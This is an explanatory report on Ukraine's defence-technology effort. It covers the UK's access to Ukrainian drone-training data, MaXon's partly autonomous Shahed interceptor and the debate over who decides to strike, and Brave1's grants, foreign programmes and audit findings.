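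On 25 September, Britain's defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Avengers Labs, especially for technology that keeps working when communications or satellite navigation fail (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). The companies will work inside a secure system and can't download the images. Ukraine removes identifying details and releases the data after a delay to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting.

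In return, Britain offers researchers, technology companies and joint projects. It also agreed to let the missile maker MBDA release classified information on British components of the SCALP long-range missile, so that Ukraine can set up assembly lines. DroneXL (2026) treated the release as part of the exchange for the data, though the British government presented it as a separate decision.

Some of the partnership's benefits will have little to do with Ukraine's war. One of its first pilot projects uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect British bases from protesters and spies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. A defence source told Janes that Britain was also considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions".

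### Palantir and the security of the data

Both platforms create a security risk, because a leak could show Russia which of its vehicles Ukrainian software recognises and from what angles. To reduce this risk, the ministry screens users and keeps the images in one place. Firms that apply to Avengers Labs must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, no business there and no sanctions against them.

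The ban on downloads protects the images better than it protects the models trained on them. A finished model has to leave the platform to be used in a drone, and Russia regularly recovers crashed drones. Bondar reported that encryption makes the software much harder to copy than the hardware, which an enemy can imitate within weeks. Encryption should slow Russian engineers down, but it may not stop them.

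More than 100 Ukrainian firms now develop military software in the Dataroom, which depends on the American company Palantir. They might lose access at short notice if Palantir changed its terms or the US government restricted what it could supply. Security checks on users do not reduce this risk. The launch announcement did not give the terms of the contract or state whether Palantir's staff can see the images.

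Ukraine's own soldiers collect the footage and its own firms build the models, so it could in principle replace Palantir's software, though this would take time. The DELTA team's platform also holds images of Shaheds and is a partial fallback. Even with these safeguards, it would still be unclear who can see the data in the meantime.

### The MaXon interceptor

MaXon Systems, a Kyiv start-up, makes a small fixed-wing drone to intercept Shaheds. In its 2025 trials, piloted interceptors did well in good weather with a skilled pilot and much worse otherwise. A crew steering by camera could also chase only one target at a time, while Russia was sending Shaheds in groups from several directions.

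Brave1 was among the company's investors, according to Tech.eu's *MaXon Systems secures funding to build autonomous air defence* (2026). On 22 May 2026 it reported that the system had passed combat trials in the Kharkiv region, and Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced the success again on 8 June. (DroneXL (2026) gives 8 June as the date of the first confirmed interceptions, but this is probably just the date of the announcement.)

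The division of labour below comes from UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously* and Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026), which drew on an interview with MaXon's chief executive, Oleksiy Solntsev.

| Stage | The operator | The machine |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | presses a button | takes off, climbs to a set height and waits |
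| Choice of target | picks a Shahed on the screen and presses Start | displays targets tracked by radar |
| Flight to the target | can choose the speed and method of approach, or cancel | flies there on autopilot without satellite navigation |
| Final approach | can cancel | recognises the Shahed, locks on and strikes it |

Many Ukrainian firms had automated the final approach. MaXon went further by automating the launch and the flight that bring the interceptor close enough for its camera to take over. It bought the technology for the final approach from a Dutch company it has not named, so here too Ukraine relies on a foreign supplier.

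The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine said in *Next-generation interceptors* that the technology automates "95% of the full interception cycle". This figure measures how much of the work is automated, not how often the interceptor hits its target. Defence Blog reported "90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions" with minor corrections by pilots, which could mean that pilots stepped in on 5 to 10 percent of flights or that they did a little of the work on every flight. Solntsev spoke only of several confirmed kills, which don't give a hit rate without the number of launches. MaXon does not seem to have published a hit rate since.

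Two other 95% figures add to the confusion. SOFX's *Ukraine Develops AI-Powered Interceptor Drone That Autonomously Downs Shaheds* (2026), an article on MaXon, mentions Fedorov's national target of intercepting 95% of all aerial threats. DroneXL credits Merops, an American interceptor, with a 95% hit rate, but only once a pilot has brought it within sight of the target.

A better benchmark is the overall success rate of Ukrainian interceptor drones, which was above 60% of missions according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). MaXon's interceptor costs about $3,500. At a 60% success rate, destroying each Shahed would take around $5,800 worth of interceptors, while Russia is thought to spend $40,000 to $80,000 building one. Even if only one interceptor in ten hit its target, Ukraine would spend less than Russia. The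 hit rate matters more than the cost to people on the ground, because other defences have to stop every Shahed that an interceptor misses.

Speed may become a bigger problem than accuracy. MaXon's interceptor reaches 300 kilometres an hour for a few minutes, which is fast enough to catch a propeller-driven Shahed at about 185 but not Russia's jet-powered versions, which fly at 400 to 500. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said on 4 June that Russia planned to make half of its long-range attack drones jet-powered, according to Janes. MaXon was working on a faster model. In June it was still preparing its first order from a unit, and codification was not complete.

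### Who decides to strike

Ukrainian officials say that people choose the targets, including for MaXon's interceptor. By their account, even this machine does not meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon. Bondar likewise found that people still made the decisions to attack and could override the software.

A pilot can call off an attack only while in contact with the drone, and terminal guidance is designed to let the drone finish its attack after contact is lost. If a civilian car pulls up beside the marked vehicle after that, the drone will keep going. The interceptor's operator, too, can presumably cancel "at any moment" only if the command gets through.

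The ministry describes more autonomy in its account of Avengers Labs than in its account of the interceptor. It lists two common uses for models trained there. In one, the operator picks the target and the drone steers itself on the final approach. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If acting includes attacking, this second use would meet the American definition, because a person would have chosen the area and the kind of target, but nobody would have looked at the particular vehicle or soldier before the strike.

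Ukraine had no definition of "autonomous" of its own in law or policy when Bondar wrote, and the ministry's 2026 announcements on AI training and interceptors don't include one. The entry rules the ministry lists for Avengers Labs cover a firm's owners, location and sanctions record, but not what its models may later do. Without a definition, it is hard to say when an "autonomous" drone would need extra tests or a senior officer's approval.

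The case for going ahead is that Ukraine is short of soldiers, a crew can't steer by hand against dozens of Shaheds at once, and Russia is going ahead too. Stepanenko reported that Russia was testing groups of two to six drones that could reportedly select their own targets and strike without an operator's approval.

These arguments are strongest for air defence. A Shahed has no crew who could surrender and no civilian use. The main dangers are that the interceptor misidentifies a friendly aircraft as a Shahed or that wreckage falls on people below. Waiting for someone to confirm the target could lead to deaths in the city the drone is heading for.

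A person on the ground may be a civilian, a soldier, or a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, and telling them apart can depend on a gesture. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and regulate those that target objects. Vehicles can be nearly as hard to judge. ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition system that Bondar examined, can identify infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans, but a correct label for a minivan doesn't show who is inside. Ukraine gives its crews far more points for a prisoner than for a kill, but if a drone has lost its link, no operator can see a soldier raise his hands to surrender.

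## Larger grants, foreign partners and a change of minister, 2025 to 2026

A few thousand dollars could help a start-up build a prototype drone, but developing a ballistic missile takes far more money. Brave1 therefore began awarding much larger grants to a small number of firms to get missiles, air defences and explosives made in Ukraine. It also looked for foreign partners to share the cost, and its work continued through a change of defence minister in 2026.

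### Where the grant money went

The total funding Brave1 has provided nearly tripled in the seventeen months to September 2026. The late-2025 figures below come from Censor.NET's *Brave1 launches new grant programme for Ukrainian component manufacturers* (2025), the summer 2026 figures from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, and the latest from Компьютерное Обозрение's *Brave1 вже профінансував українські defense-розробки на 6,2 млрд грн* (2026).

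| Date reported | Grants since 2023 | Total value | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 540 | UAH 2.2 billion | UAH 4.1 million |
| Late 2025 | over 700 | over UAH 2.6 billion | UAH 3.7 million |
| Mid-2026 | over 750 | UAH 3.7 billion | UAH 4.9 million |
| Summer 2026 | nearly 1,000 | over UAH 5.8 billion | UAH 5.8 million |
| September 2026 | over 1,000 | UAH 6.2 billion | UAH 6 million |

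The mid-2026 figures were probably several months old, because they include only about 50 more grants than the late-2025 count, and the Defence Ministry soon reported nearly 1,000.

By September 2026 Brave1 had awarded 977 ordinary grants worth UAH 2.3 billion, or about $52,000 each, three times the first-year average. Makers of aerial drones received 215 of them and makers of ground robots received 199. Another 34 projects had won grant competitions, in which the state specifies what it wants and firms propose to develop it. These projects received UAH 3.7 billion, or about $2.4 million each, which was 60% of all the grant money although they accounted for only 3% of the awards. The competitions funded work on cruise and ballistic missiles, anti-aircraft missiles, autonomy and explosives.

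Ukraine's state audit body, the Accounting Chamber, found the same pattern earlier. Between January 2024 and June 2025, the state's Innovation Development Fund, which provides Brave1's grants, financed 437 ordinary grants worth UAH 745 million and signed ten competition contracts worth UAH 2.2 billion, as dev.ua (2025) reported. A few contracts of that size would explain why Fedorov counted $8 million in grants in October 2024 and Kushnerska counted more than $50 million six months later.

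These totals count awards, which differ from both the budget and the money firms have received. The state budgeted UAH 2.9 billion for 2025. Budget money first becomes part of the Fund's capital, according to a 2024 budget report by the Ministry of Digital Transformation (Мінцифри). The Fund then signs contracts with firms and pays them. It received UAH 3.4 billion in the eighteen months the auditors examined and committed a little over UAH 2.9 billion of it. Yet some months later Brave1 gave its own total since 2023 as just over UAH 2.6 billion. Brave1 may have left out unpaid contracts, but it doesn't seem to have published a separate total for payments.

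Euromaidan Press reported $50 million in grants as of June 2026, when UAH 3.7 billion was worth about $82 million. The difference between awards and payments probably doesn't explain this gap. The $50 million figure looks out of date, like the article's procurement total, because the article also counts 3,600 registered products, while Brave1 already had more than 4,800 in late 2025. Alternatively, the figure may exclude the competitions, since ordinary grants alone came to about $51 million by September.

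### What a firm can apply for

An ordinary grant is worth up to UAH 500,000, 2 million, 4 million or 8 million, depending on the product's technology readiness level. In 2024 the maximum was UAH 2 million. When Brave1 expanded the programme in 2025, it also halved the review time for applications to six weeks, according to dev.ua's *Brave1 launches new grants worth UAH 2.7 billion for defense technologies* (2025). The Fund's supervisory board considers each application twice, before and after staff check the documents.

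That expansion came with a promise that developers would receive UAH 2.7 billion by the end of 2025. Brave1's total rose by only about UAH 400 million between April and late autumn, so the promise looks optimistic unless much of the year's money was paid before April.

In summer 2026 Brave1 and the armed forces added 53 priorities in nine areas, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects* (2026). The new priorities include drone swarms, torpedoes, laser weapons and jammers that work against glide bombs. A separate programme offers up to UAH 8 million for technology at any stage of readiness, though projects are expected to end with a working prototype. Since late 2025 makers of motors, cameras, antennas and other components have also been able to apply for up to UAH 8 million, because Ukraine wants to depend less on imported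 parts.

Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, explained how the cluster chose its priorities in РБК-Україна's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд* (2026). Brave1 at first funded many immature ideas that could not find money elsewhere, but later dropped fields in which firms no longer needed early support and promoted those the market had neglected. His example was remote control, which lets a pilot fly a drone from a distant bunker instead of sitting beside an antenna that the enemy may attack. Brave1 made remote control a focus in 2025, and Hrytseniuk said it was standard for interceptor drones a year later.

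The explosives money was instead meant to expand production. Six companies won a competition for projects worth UAH 944 million, of which the state will pay UAH 620 million and the companies the rest. The state's share averages just over UAH 100 million per company, more than forty times the average ordinary grant.

The Defence Ministry offered "more than UAH 100 million per project" in one announcement of its next competitions, but gave the same sum as the total funding in another. The first version fits the earlier awards better, since the 34 competition winners received about UAH 109 million on average.

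The ministry also calls Brave1 Europe's largest venture investor in defence technology. Venture investors buy shares in companies and hope to sell them at a profit, but Brave1's grants are non-repayable support under its 2024 grant regulation, so comparing them with investors' funds is of little use. Brave1 counted more than $105 million in private investment in over 50 Ukrainian defence start-ups in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine, France to Launch Joint Defense-Tech Startup Grant Program* (2026).

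### Foreign programmes

By autumn 2026 Brave1 had a long list of foreign programmes, but they had reached very different stages.

| Programme | Who pays | Announced sum | Latest reported stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU4UA Defence Tech | European Union | €3.3 million | 11 grants worth UAH 81 million awarded by September |
| BraveTech EU, second phase | European Defence Agency | €35 million to the end of 2028 | six firms selected for trials |
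| UNITE–Brave NATO | NATO and Ukraine, half each | €10 million | first applications due by 3 August |
| Brave France | France and Ukraine, half each | €20 million | launched in June |
| Brave Germany | Germany and Ukraine, half each | not given | launched in May |
| Brave Norway and Brave Lithuania | each partner and Ukraine, half each | not given | operating rules approved in June |

EU4UA Defence Tech has the smallest published budget of these programmes and the clearest results. Its first round was for fast interceptors and radars at or near the prototype stage. Applicants went through a compliance check, a military assessment and a pitch. A committee from Brave1, the Defence Ministry, the General Staff, the EU's defence innovation office in Kyiv and a Ukrainian regulatory reform office then chose the winners, according to *EU4UA Defence Tech* (2025) by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.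 The maximum grant of €150,000 is slightly less than the UAH 8 million maximum of Brave1's standard programme. Fedorov said in the same source that it was twice what the standard programme offered, but he may have been comparing it with the UAH 4 million step.

Militarnyi's *Interceptors & Radar Systems* (2026) reported that twelve companies won and had six months to refine and test their products. By September Brave1 counted 11 grants, so one winner had probably not signed a contract. The programme was for interceptors that could reach 450 kilometres an hour, fast enough to catch some of the jet-powered Shaheds that outrun MaXon's drone. InternetUA reported that in July Brave1 opened a round for less mature work on propellers, batteries, power electronics and frames, with up to €33,000 for each of 20 teams.

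The €35 million for BraveTech EU is much more money, but little of it may reach Ukrainian firms. The European Defence Agency will spend it on organising trials in realistic conditions. All six firms in the first group come from EU countries, according to the agency's *EDA will work with the first group of innovators* (2026). They will test their products, such as drone swarms, ground robots and radio networks, in Portugal with help from Portuguese army experts. Four will continue in 2027. Ukrainian officers help to shape the tests, and Ukraine may eventually get useful equipment from them. Ukrainian developers can take part through Brave1's special grants, and in August they could apply to technology contests on autonomous drones and missile guidance, RBC-Ukraine reported.

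UNITE–Brave NATO requires a Ukrainian firm and a firm from a NATO country to apply together. NATO pays the allied firm from its assistance package for Ukraine, and Ukraine's digital ministry pays the Ukrainian firm, according to NCIA (2026), the NATO agency running the competition. Each side can receive €250,000 or €500,000. At the higher rate, the €10 million would fund ten teams. The Ukrainian partner submits the first application, both partners pass a compliance check and submit a full proposal, and whatever they build must be tested in Ukraine, according to InternetUA's *Brave1 та НАТО виділяють до 1 млн євро на спільні оборонні розробки* (2026). In April NATO expected the competition to open in spring, but teams were still submitting first applications at the end of July. NATO and Ukraine have said they are prepared to increase the funding to €50 million.

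The agreements with individual countries are at an earlier stage. Brave1 and France's defence innovation agency first signed a letter of intent, which committed neither side to a particular sum. BlackSeaNews' *Brave France* (2026) reported that they launched Brave France in June. That month Ukraine's government approved common rules for the NATO programme and for those with France, Germany, Norway and Lithuania. The rules provide for equal funding, joint boards to judge the projects and compulsory tests in Ukraine. The partners could prepare joint competitions only after this approval, according to Melnychenko's *The Cabinet of Ministers has opened up access to international grants* (2026). The government put the combined budget at over €100 million. If the partners split the cost equally, about half will be Ukraine's own money.

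### Test in Ukraine, Airbus and Saab

Another reason for foreign companies to work with Brave1 is its Test in Ukraine programme, which lets them try out equipment in conditions close to combat and receive data on how it performed. A proving ground in western Europe can't reproduce the jamming that drones meet at the front, or an enemy who changes tactics in response to them. Ukrainian units get to try equipment they might otherwise never see and can tell its makers what to fix.

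Brave1 signed a memorandum with Airbus Defence and Space on those terms in summer 2026. The two will set up joint teams for projects ranging from basic research to modernising existing equipment. Airbus will test its technology with Ukrainian forces at the front and use the results in development, according to sUAS News' *Airbus and Brave1 partner to boost Ukrainian defence innovation* (2026). Brave1 gains access to engineers who have built large aircraft and their systems, experience that few of its start-ups have.

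The Swedish manufacturer Saab also signed an agreement. Like the Airbus agreement, it is part of Brave Prime, a Brave1 initiative that is meant to attract the world's large arms companies. The Defence Ministry explained that Ukraine risked losing valuable knowledge if it worked only with small and medium-sized firms. Neither agreement came with a published sum or an order for equipment. For now they give Airbus and Saab access to Ukraine's testing system, and any benefit to Ukraine depends on later projects.

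### A change of minister

Fedorov moved from the digital ministry to the defence ministry in January 2026, and Bornyakov became acting digital minister. Brave1's operations director, Zabolotna, told 24 Канал in August that Brave1 was still subordinate to the digital ministry, although it worked very closely with the defence ministry. But Fedorov, who had initiated Brave1, now ran the ministry that bought its members' weapons, and that summer Brave1 updated its grant priorities at his direction.

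The arrangement ended after half a year, when Fedorov lost his post in July during a conflict with the army command. Protests followed. In August parliament confirmed Yevhenii Khmara as defence minister. UNITED24 Media's *Who Is Yevhen Khmara, Ukraine’s New Defense Minister* (2026) describes his combat background and plans.

Brave1 remained involved in state grants after losing its patron. On 30 October Khmara told its manufacturers that the state was opening grant competitions for air-to-air missiles and Ukrainian-made radars, and that one for turbojet engines would follow. He wanted a cheaper way to shoot down jet-powered drones, and he also asked developers for ways to counter glide bombs, according to Militarnyi's *Development of Air-to-Air Missiles and Radars* (2026). The government newspaper Урядовий кур’єр presented the competitions as a joint project of both ministries and Brave1.

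Much of this was already on the list that Brave1 and the Defence Ministry published under Fedorov, which included radars, missiles launched from drones and defences against glide bombs. Khmara seems to have kept Fedorov's programme, at least for air defence. Opening a competition is an early step, and it matters more whether the winners receive their money and then an order.

Responsibility for Brave1 remains divided. Hrytseniuk and Zabolotna manage it, the digital ministry oversees it, and the defence ministry has a strong say in what it should fund. The Innovation Development Fund signs the grant contracts after its supervisory board votes.

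### The audit and the complaints

The Accounting Chamber (Рахункова палата) completed its audit of defence innovation in December 2025. It credited the system with technological results, and some of the products the Fund had financed were in combat use. But the auditors found that Ukraine had funded defence innovation until 2025 without a suitable strategy or proper rules. The strategy the government approved in late 2024 covered only digital technology. The auditors also found that the digital ministry played the leading role without formally belonging to the defence sector, and that no legal act defined the term "Brave1" or its limits. The lack of a definition is more awkward because Hrytseniuk has described Brave1 as the single legal entity that connects manufacturers, the armed forces and investors.

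The auditors also criticised the lack of clear performance targets. Without them, nobody can judge whether the UAH 745 million in ordinary grants succeeded. A count of codified products would help, but would not show whether firms could have developed them without a grant.

Fedorov presented the audit as a vindication. ArmyInform's *Accounting Chamber* (2025) reported that he said the auditors had found the grants effective in speeding up new technology. The auditors did recognise results, but they also concluded that the state needed clearer rules and a better way of selecting projects.

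The auditors gave an example of poor selection. Two projects had received money despite experts' reservations, and the developers later failed to submit reports or give access to their records. According to Delo.ua's *Отримати грант і не створити зброю* (2026), the Fund cancelled the contracts and decided to demand back almost UAH 2 million. That is less than 0.3% of the ordinary grants the auditors examined, so the case points to a weakness in the procedure rather than large losses. Firms must also repay a grant if they misuse it or give false information, but a failed test alone does not require repayment, because such a rule would deter most developers from attempting difficult projects.

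In response, the Fund had by May 2026 amended its grant rules to ensure that the supervisory board considers applications properly and in full, according to the Chamber's follow-up (Рахункова палата, 2026). The change should make it harder for the board to pass over experts' objections without discussing them, but the board can still reject them.

Manufacturers have a more basic concern about what happens after the prototype. In August 2026 Ihor Fedirko, who heads an association of Ukrainian arms makers, discussed the problem in РБК-Україна's *Чи стане Brave1 українською DARPA та чи буде зброя на фронті* (2026). (DARPA is the Pentagon's advanced research agency.) Billions of hryvnias for buying weapons were stuck because the state had not started up its planned "competence centres". Officials had partly solved a related problem with technical specifications within a few days. Such delays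 can hurt a small firm more than getting only a small grant, because the firm has to keep paying its engineers while it waits for an order.

Hrytseniuk said the grants were not noticeable beside what the state spends on finished weapons. Units were ordering about UAH 5 billion of equipment a month with ePoints alone, so all the grants Brave1 had awarded since 2023 would cover little more than five weeks of those orders. But he argued that a technology which made weapons cheaper or more effective would benefit every later purchase. That argument depends on the state buying the products.
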